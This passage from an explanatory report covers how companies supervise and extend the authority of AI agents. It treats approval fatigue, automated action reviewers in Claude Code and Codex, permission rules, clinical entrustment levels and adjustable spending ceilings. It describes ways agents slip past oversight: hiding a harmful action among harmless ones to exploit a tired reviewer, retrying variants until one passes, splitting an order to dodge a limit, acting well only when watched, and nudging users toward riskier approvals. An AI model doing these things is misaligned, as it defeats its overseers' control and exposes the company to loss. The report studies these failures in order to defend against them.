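With q at 90% and the same costs as before, the threshold is 89.6%. An agent that is 95% likely to be right should carry on, because the other model is more likely to make a mistake. Under the simpler test, it would ask. That test is good enough where a wrongful refusal causes only a short delay, as when the manager holds back an invoice for a day. Shaikh also finds that being confidently wrong is the most damaging error, and that the agent's estimate of b matters more than a cleverer rule.

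The catch rate, h, also depends on the company's own choices. *READY or Not* (2026) points out that sending a reviewer only the hardest cases may lower the reviewer's success rate. Sending too many cases can also lower it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 actions perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent this reviewer all 125 actions in a mostly difficult set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the set.

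An attacker could exploit a fatigued reviewer. In the same simulation, a harmful action hidden behind 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time when the system escalated 88% of routine actions, and never when it escalated 26%. Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the exact figures mean little. But if attention does run out, one drawback of asking a question is that it worsens the answers to later ones.

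How much work an agent loses by waiting for an answer also depends on what else it can do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which models several agents sharing one person's attention, finds that an agent with more work it can do independently may do best to ask sooner. That makes sense, because the agent can do that work while it waits. The purchasing agent can send its question about the chairs in the morning and spend the day on other invoices.

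A company should use the test to decide where to set limits, but the agent should not use it to decide whether to respect them. An agent that believed the £12,000 order was harmless would estimate the loss at almost nothing and conclude that it did not need to ask.

### What the approver sees

An approver can catch only the problems that are visible in the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw the command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but it doesn't show the user what the file contains. Citigroup's trader had a similar problem, because the warning box showed only 18 of 711 warnings.

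Even a complete description of an action is sometimes not enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed may lie elsewhere. For example, a £4,500 order for shelving looks fine until the purchasing manager learns that it is the fourth that day.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists what an escalation should contain, including who owns the decision, what is at stake, the evidence, the options, why the software cannot decide, what is on hold, what will restart it and the agent's recommendation. The reviewer should make an independent judgement before seeing the recommendation. An agent that has chosen a supplier will probably describe the choice favourably. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also reports a warning from Google DeepMind that attackers may use harmless-looking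 summaries to mislead reviewers. For a change of bank details, the manager should therefore see the original invoice and the company's records as well as the agent's account of them.

The approver may also need more options than "yes" and "no". According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for confirmation or hand control to a person, who can then change the details. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. If the purchasing manager rejects a £6,000 order because the company does not need the goods, the agent should not resubmit it as two orders of £3,000.

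When nobody answers, the Treasury's rule that silence is not consent is a good default for payments. Claude Code likewise blocks an action if its automated reviewer fails to return a verdict. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, distinguishes a reviewer's timeout from a refusal, and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action is unsafe. The agent can reasonably ask again later after a timeout, but not after a refusal. Going ahead without an answer makes sense only where someone can easily undo the result, as with an order for paper that the company can cancel.

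### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention of people who have to approve many actions. Claude Code used to ask its users before it ran most commands, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 2% were dangerous. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which is stronger evidence, although many may have just wanted a better plan. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission requests.

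To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though the command never ran.

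The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% of commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. At the illustrative prices above, that drop would reduce the value of a question from £1.70 to £0.50.

This is good evidence that people working through routine requests overlook even obvious dangers, since the testers did not know which request mattered and the software judged the same commands. It is weaker evidence about an engineer guarding a live database. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have assumed nothing in a test environment could do harm. The decline over a session fits fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the test at random. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the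 start.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic was testing a product it sells. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepted that automated review is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it would still let through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the system resists hidden instructions from attackers.

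### How the automated reviewer works

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a second model, called the classifier, takes over most of the user's approvals. Claude Code first applies any fixed rules that allow or forbid the action. It then lets through most actions that only read information or edit files in the project's folder. The classifier reviews nearly everything else before it happens.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage review. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons about the case before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, it raised the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases,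 the true share after the second stage could easily be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of what it has read. An agent therefore cannot influence the classifier by claiming that "the user already approved this", and instructions hidden in a web page cannot reach it directly. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse when it was given this material. Without it, however, the classifier sometimes cannot determine where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

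In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but judged that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent to the new one. The purchasing agent's reviewer could make the same mistake if a manager wrote "please sort out Northgate's account" and the agent then tried to pay Northgate £12,000.

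Anthropic's documentation on *permission modes* now requires a user who wants to clear a blocked action to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. The approval covers only that action unless the user makes it a standing approval. If the user says "wait until I review", the restriction lasts until the user lifts it, even if Claude decides that the condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time it checks an action, so it can lose a restriction that context compaction has removed, as probably happened to Summer Yue's instruction. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule that blocks the action.

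When the classifier blocks something, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts asking the user again, which stops an agent from trying variations until one gets through. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action does not run, but Claude continues its other work. Auto mode also encourages Claude to ask fewer clarifying questions, so the user gets more checks on dangerous actions but may get fewer questions about unclear ones.

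OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the *sandbox*, a restricted area where Codex may act freely. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in three. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, which give it more context but also more text that might mislead it.

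These rates depend heavily on the cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of tasks that make the user's goal clear but deliberately leave unclear how far the agent may go. Auto mode missed about four in five of the actions that went too far. Some of those actions never reached the classifier, but it also missed most of the ones that did. It wrongly blocked far more legitimate actions than in Anthropic's own tests. Ji and colleagues attribute these results to the different kind of task and do not think they contradict the 17%. They tested the April version, which Anthropic has since strengthened, but a company should still expect an automated reviewer to be much better at recognising an obviously dangerous act than at working out what a vague instruction permits.

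### Rules that say "ask"

People could avoid many permission requests by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026) with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were part of the job and seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

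One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | Share of out-of-scope actions stopped | Requests per person |
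|---|---|---|
| People approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model referred some actions to them | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| People set rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

After adjustment, the group with rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less often than the group that approved every action. The difference between the group with rules and the group with the model was smaller and less certain.

114 of the 140 rules required the agent to ask, so participants still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they saw, while people who were asked about every action approved only 40%. In the group with rules, 148 out-of-scope actions went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

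It is not clear why people who had written rules became more willing to approve requests. Those who would have refused an action may have chosen "never" for it, so the agent didn't ask them about it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because more out-of-scope actions went ahead in that group even when the ones that "never" blocked are counted. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

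The experiment had no real money or data at stake, and its four categories were so broad that "never" was rarely a sensible choice. Banning all spending would have blocked the taxi to the airport as well as the lounge pass. That does not explain every "ask", because only 10 of the 35 participants in the group chose "never" for private information, which none of the assigned work required. Yan concludes that "ask" is not a neutral compromise, since the decision then depends on the person's state when the request arrives.

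Narrower rules would probably help. The purchasing agent, for example, must ask only in specific cases, such as when bank details have changed. Yan suggests that software could detect patterns in a person's approvals and propose such rules for that person to confirm. The confirmation is essential because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

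### People, software and independence

People did much better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, stopping 59.6% of out-of-scope actions when they reviewed everything. They had only 18 decisions to make, each request described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of scope. In Anthropic's study, a single dangerous command appeared among many routine ones. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but the results are consistent with people being able to judge a few clear questions far better than a stream of technical ones.

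Software is better than people at checking many similar actions. In Anthropic's study, its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Reid and colleagues warn that people who oversee fast agents can stop paying attention long before anything visibly goes wrong.

Having a person check everything the software has approved may achieve little. In Anthropic's study, the classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six. A person who is allowed to overrule the software can also approve out-of-scope actions. In Yan's second group, the model referred all seven such actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

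The simulated assistant was working for the participants, so that 46% is not simply a failure. If someone is offered $12 travel insurance and decides to buy it, that decision authorises the purchase, even though the original request didn't include it. In a company, the approver is usually spending the company's money and can approve only what their authority covers. An office assistant who lacks the authority to spend £12,000 does not authorise an order of that size by clicking "yes".

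The same applies to software. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls its system "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". An automated reviewer can check whether an order matches what the purchasing manager approved, but it can't approve a £12,000 order itself unless the company changes its matrix to allow that. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

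The approver, whether a person or a program, should be independent of the agent that asks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody approve an output they benefit from, much as employees should not approve their own purchases. An AI agent has no use for the goods it buys, but its developer has trained it to finish tasks. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this training pressures an agent to treat a request for approval as another obstacle, so they give the decision to a separate agent that only reviews.

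A separate reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the agent. Société Générale's control staff often relied on Kerviel for theirs. A reviewer that is a second copy of the same model may make the same mistakes as the agent, such as misreading an invoice in the same way. The agent should not be able to choose its approver, because it could then take a refused order to a more lenient manager.

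A human approver also needs enough time and knowledge to say no. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval becomes a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states. The approval rate will not show whether this has happened, since OpenAI's reviewer approved about 99% of real requests and still refused 90% of the artificial cases in which an agent went too far. A better method is to send reviewers some proposals that are wrong and block them from taking effect. Once a month, for instance, the company could send the purchasing manager an invoice with a false account number, which the payment system will refuse whatever the manager decides. If the manager approves it, the company should first check how many other requests the manager had to answer that day.

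## Extending and withdrawing authority

Suppose the purchasing agent has paid 300 invoices under supervision without a mistake, and the purchasing manager proposes to raise its limit. The record matters, since nobody should give more authority to an agent that does its present work badly, but somebody still has to decide whether the company wants the agent to do more. Hospitals make the same kind of decision about junior doctors, who have to treat real patients before they finish their training.

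### How hospitals extend a trainee's authority

Many training programmes divide clinical work into *entrustable professional activities* (EPAs), an idea that the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate introduced in 2005. An EPA is a piece of work that a supervisor can hand over to a trainee who has shown enough competence, such as assessing and managing patients with vertigo. *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* distinguishes EPAs, which describe the work, from competencies, which describe the learner. Most EPAs require several competencies, and most competencies are needed for several EPAs.

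A trainee has a level of supervision for each EPA. Taiwan's national scheme for ear, nose and throat doctors has five levels:

1. The trainee only watches.
2. The trainee acts under direct supervision, with the supervisor ready to step in.
3. The trainee acts under indirect supervision, and the supervisor responds when needed.
4. The trainee works independently.
5. The trainee supervises more junior doctors.

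The same doctor can be at different levels for different work. The Taiwanese scheme expects final-year trainees to reach level 5 for breathing emergencies but only level 4 for facial plastic surgery.

Competence alone is not enough for a trainee to move up a level. *Bridging the gap* describes a setting where first-year doctors in the emergency department must be supervised at all times, so even an excellent one may be unable to reach level 4 that year. The hospital has decided how much risk to accept from first-year doctors as a group, regardless of any one doctor's skill.

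Supervisors make most decisions about a trainee's authority on the spot. According to *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, these decisions are often implicit and guided by what the service needs. A supervisor might let a senior student interview a 29-year-old with a cough alone, but reconsider if the patient is a 49-year-old with chest pain. For lasting changes in authority, programmes often rely on a committee that reviews many observations of the trainee.

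### How reliable the judgements are

*Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 Taiwanese trainees by 448 senior doctors. Differences between trainees explained only 26.9% of the variation in ratings. Another 10.8% came from some raters being stricter than others, and 10.4% from particular raters being stricter or more lenient with particular trainees. The largest share, 40.1%, came from the individual encounter and whatever else the model could not explain.

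The researchers measured the dependability of a set of ratings with a coefficient called phi:

Φ = variance between trainees ÷ (variance between trainees + error variance)

For a single rating, Φ is about 0.27. If every further rating came from a new rater, task and setting, ten ratings would raise it to about 0.79, because the errors would average out. In practice, the same raters, tasks and settings recur, so Φ rises more slowly. Chen and colleagues estimated 0.65 for ten well-spread ratings, and 0.80 for 30 ratings from six raters across six EPAs and four settings.

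Adding ratings from the same people helps much less. *Direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS) assessment in diagnostic gastroscopy*, a study of a related kind of assessment, found that three ratings from each of three assessors were enough to pass a reliability threshold of 0.70. Two assessors could not reach it even with 20 ratings each. A company judging its purchasing agent should therefore have several people check its work on different kinds of purchase, rather than rely on one manager's approval of 300 stationery invoices.

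A dependable rating can still be wrong if all the raters make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the ratings predicted patient outcomes. Their main model also did not adjust for year of training, so part of the 26.9% probably reflects seniority. *Ward rounds in internal medicine* notes that there is no gold standard for deciding when a trainee is ready for a task.

Trainees' own opinions are not a reliable substitute either. In *Trainee anaesthetist self-assessment using an entrustment scale in workplace-based assessment*, trainees and supervisors gave the same rating on a nine-point scale only 32% of the time, though two-thirds of the trainees' ratings were within one point of the supervisors'. The trainees usually rated themselves lower than their supervisors did. AI models tend to make the more dangerous error of overestimating their own accuracy, which is a good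 reason not to let an agent decide when it has earned a higher limit.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is, whatever its capability. They define five levels by the role that the user plays. The purchasing agent could work at any of them with the same model and the same tools:

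| Level | User's role | How the purchasing agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee does the buying and asks the agent to compare prices |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent divide the orders, and the employee can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and places the orders, and asks the employee for preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the employee only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important step |
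| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the employee can only read the log or shut it down |

These levels describe only the agent's autonomy, so the company would still have to set its authority separately.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, a tester would first let it work alone and then add help until it succeeded often enough. An agent that succeeded alone on all the main tasks would count as level 5. This test fits their own argument badly, because it measures how little help the agent needs, which is a form of capability. It would not show whether the agent stays within its permissions, and AuthorizationBench found no correlation between finishing tasks and staying in scope. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of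 agents' autonomy also rely on capability benchmarks.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers at the oil company ExxonMobil first rate what a system can do, from C1 to C5, and then decide what it may do, from A1 to A5. The capability score sets the highest permission the system could receive, and reviewers choose a lower one if the risk is too great.

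Two of the company's systems run one level below what they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could pursue that goal unsupervised (A4), but a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data, so a person supervises it and approves important steps (A3). The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (A3), but it only gives advice (A2), partly because nobody can reverse a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is installed in a well. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, so approving it does not make it reversible.

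The ExxonMobil scheme lets reviewers raise or lower a permission without testing the system's capability again. But capping permission by general capability seems too strict for narrow work. A program that reorders printer paper when stock runs low needs little intelligence, yet a company could safely let it spend up to £50 a month unsupervised. Zheng and colleagues describe how the company assigned the levels but not whether accidents became rarer, so their two examples show that the scheme is workable but not that it is effective.

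### A fixed ceiling and a limit that moves below it

Shajari proposes a way for an agent's authority to change while it works. The principal sets a ceiling. Below it, the agent has an *effective authority*, which depends on the current evidence about the agent, the conditions in which it is working and the principal's policy on risk. Effective authority can rise and fall, but it can never exceed the ceiling. For a single spending limit, the rule reduces to:

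effective limit = the lower of (ceiling, limit that policy allows on current evidence)

Evidence counts only if it is both *valid* (for example, authentic and unexpired) and *applicable*, meaning that the present situation matches the conditions under which the evidence was collected. A genuine test result for last year's model may be weak evidence about this year's.

Here is how the rule could work for the purchasing agent, whose ceiling is the £5,000 in the company's matrix:

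| Event | Limit that policy allows on the evidence | Effective limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passes tests on invoices of up to £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Several employees check its handling of larger invoices and find no errors | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| The company installs a new model, so the old tests no longer apply | £0 | £0: the agent prepares payments and a person makes them |
| The new model passes both sets of tests | £5,000 | £5,000 |
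| After a faultless year, the evidence would justify £8,000 | £8,000 | £5,000 |

In the last row, the evidence only gives the purchasing manager an argument for raising the ceiling in the matrix.

Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated trading agent. The principal set a ceiling of $30,000 per order, but the policy allowed only $10,000 based on the existing evidence. When the market entered conditions in which nobody had evaluated the agent, its limit fell to $1,000 and it could only propose simulated orders. The limit went back to $10,000 when the market returned to its earlier conditions. The model, its instructions and its credentials stayed the same.

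Another test applied two policies to the same evidence after conditions changed. The cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped real trading, while the more tolerant one allowed real orders of up to $5,000. How much authority an agent should have therefore depends on both the evidence and how much risk someone decides is acceptable.

Shajari's system also numbers each version of the agent's authority. If the purchasing agent obtained clearance for a £4,000 payment and its limit fell to £1,000 while the payment was waiting, the gateway would reject the payment because it carried an old version number.

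These controlled tests, run in one simulated setting, showed authority shrinking and recovering, but not growing gradually from a low start. The system also reacts only to connections that somebody has recorded. If the company never recorded that it had tested only invoices in English, the limit would stay at £5,000 when the first French supplier joined the list.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, also set a fixed ceiling on an agent's authority. Authority can shrink at any time but can grow toward that ceiling only if specified evidence supports the increase. They warn that the test results and task histories used to justify an increase often come from the agent's own session, which gives the agent partial control over its privileges.

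### How users extend authority in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by Claude, typically lasting about 45 seconds.)

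Anthropic thinks users extend authority gradually as their trust builds, moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Some of its data support this view. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Habit could produce much of the same pattern. Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for each action, and Anthropic acknowledges that some users may simply have changed the settings to suit themselves once they knew the product. The most experienced users were also unusually active. The figures for automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day. People who distrusted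 the agent would probably have used it less, making them less likely to reach that total.

The increase in interruptions is weak evidence of careful monitoring, because people who no longer approve each step have to interrupt if they want to change anything. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in 17% of cases they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the finding less favourably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

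To show that users' trust was earned, a study would have to find that, for a particular kind of work, they gave the agent more freedom after it did well and less after it did badly. Anthropic's figures don't show this. They probably reflect both trust and habit, and a company cannot tell from an employee's settings which of the two explains them. Now that automated review is the default, new users can skip most manual approvals without any experience of the agent.

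People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among businesses that build their own products on Claude, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This is because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but it means an agent can gain freedom on a difficult task without anyone having decided it was ready. That is a good reason to treat any increase in authority as a new decision, as Holmström does.

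### When to review or withdraw a permission

A permission rests on assumptions about the agent and its work, so a change in either should prompt a review. Feng and colleagues would require a developer to renew an agent's autonomy certificate when its model, instructions, tools or environment changed, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. Zhang and Zhang add changes that are easier to miss, such as a new stage of the task or something the agent has stored in its memory. For the purchasing agent, the triggers might be:

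| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The developer replaces the model with a newer version | A person makes the payments until the agent passes the tests again |
| New tool or access | The agent gains a tool for setting up direct debits | The tool stays off until someone grants a permission for it |
| Changed task | The agent moves from buying chairs to negotiating a cleaning contract | The agent may gather quotes, but needs a new permission to agree terms |
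| New memory | The agent saves a note from a supplier's e-mail that its invoices "need no checking" | Staff delete the note and review payments made since |
| Weaker controls | Someone switches off the check that goods have arrived | Payments stop until the check is working |
| Breach | The agent splits a £9,000 order in two | The company suspends ordering and looks for the cause |
| Lapse of time | The permission reaches its expiry date | The permission ends unless someone renews it |

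A change of task is the easiest change to overlook, because the model, tools and credentials can all stay the same. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that finishes testing a program and starts releasing it. A mistake at that stage could affect customers as well as the programmer.

Not every change needs a review. Cancelling a permission whenever a single byte changed would catch every change, but it would also keep interrupting useful work. In one of Shajari's tests, the agent correctly kept its authority after a dashboard's colours changed. The World Economic Forum would have a named person approve material changes, which leaves that person to judge what is material. An expiry date helps when that judgement is wrong or nobody noticed the change, for instance because a company altered how its tool works without renaming the tool.

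After a breach, the company should suspend the permission before investigating, because a few days of manual payments cost little. The next step should depend on the cause. If an employee mistyped the limit, correcting it may be enough. If the agent ignored a clear limit, the company should suspend every copy that uses the same model and instructions.

Shajari suggests that companies should usually withdraw an agent's authority faster than they extend it. That makes sense when the agent's mistakes could do far more harm than the delay. Withdrawing authority also requires employees who can still do the work, so the company should keep some people in practice at paying invoices themselves.

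### Whether success under supervision predicts anything

A good record under supervision may not predict how an agent will behave with more authority. Supervision can improve the record. If the purchasing manager corrected 12 of the 300 payments before they went out, the bank's records contain 300 correct payments, though the agent was wrong 4% of the time. The company should therefore judge the agent by the payments it proposed.

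Even after 300 correct proposals, an agent's true error rate could still be about 1%, which would mean one wrong payment every two weeks if it makes ten payments each working day. Raising the agent's payment limit may also expose it to attacks it has never met before, because a fraudster has more to gain from an agent that can pay £5,000 than from one that can pay £100. An agent that behaved well only because someone was checking would have the same record as one that always behaved well. Feng and colleagues raise the related worry that an agent with aims of its own could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

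The usual reply is that extending authority gradually limits the loss. If the company reviews payments every five working days, an agent limited to £4,000 a day can misspend at most £20,000 between reviews, compared with £100,000 at the full limit of £20,000 a day. If the agent is simply bad at the work, the company will probably find out while the lower limit still applies.

This reply is sound for faults that show up early, but weaker for a fault that appears only with large payments or without supervision, because every earlier stage will go well. The company can reduce this risk by letting the agent decide what to do with larger invoices while a person makes the actual payments. The company can then see how the agent handles £5,000 invoices before the agent can lose that much. This still would not expose an agent that behaves differently when nobody is checking.

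The ceiling therefore has to be low enough that the company could survive misjudging the agent. If the company could not afford to lose £100,000 in a week, it should lower the daily limit or review payments more often, however good the agent's record is.
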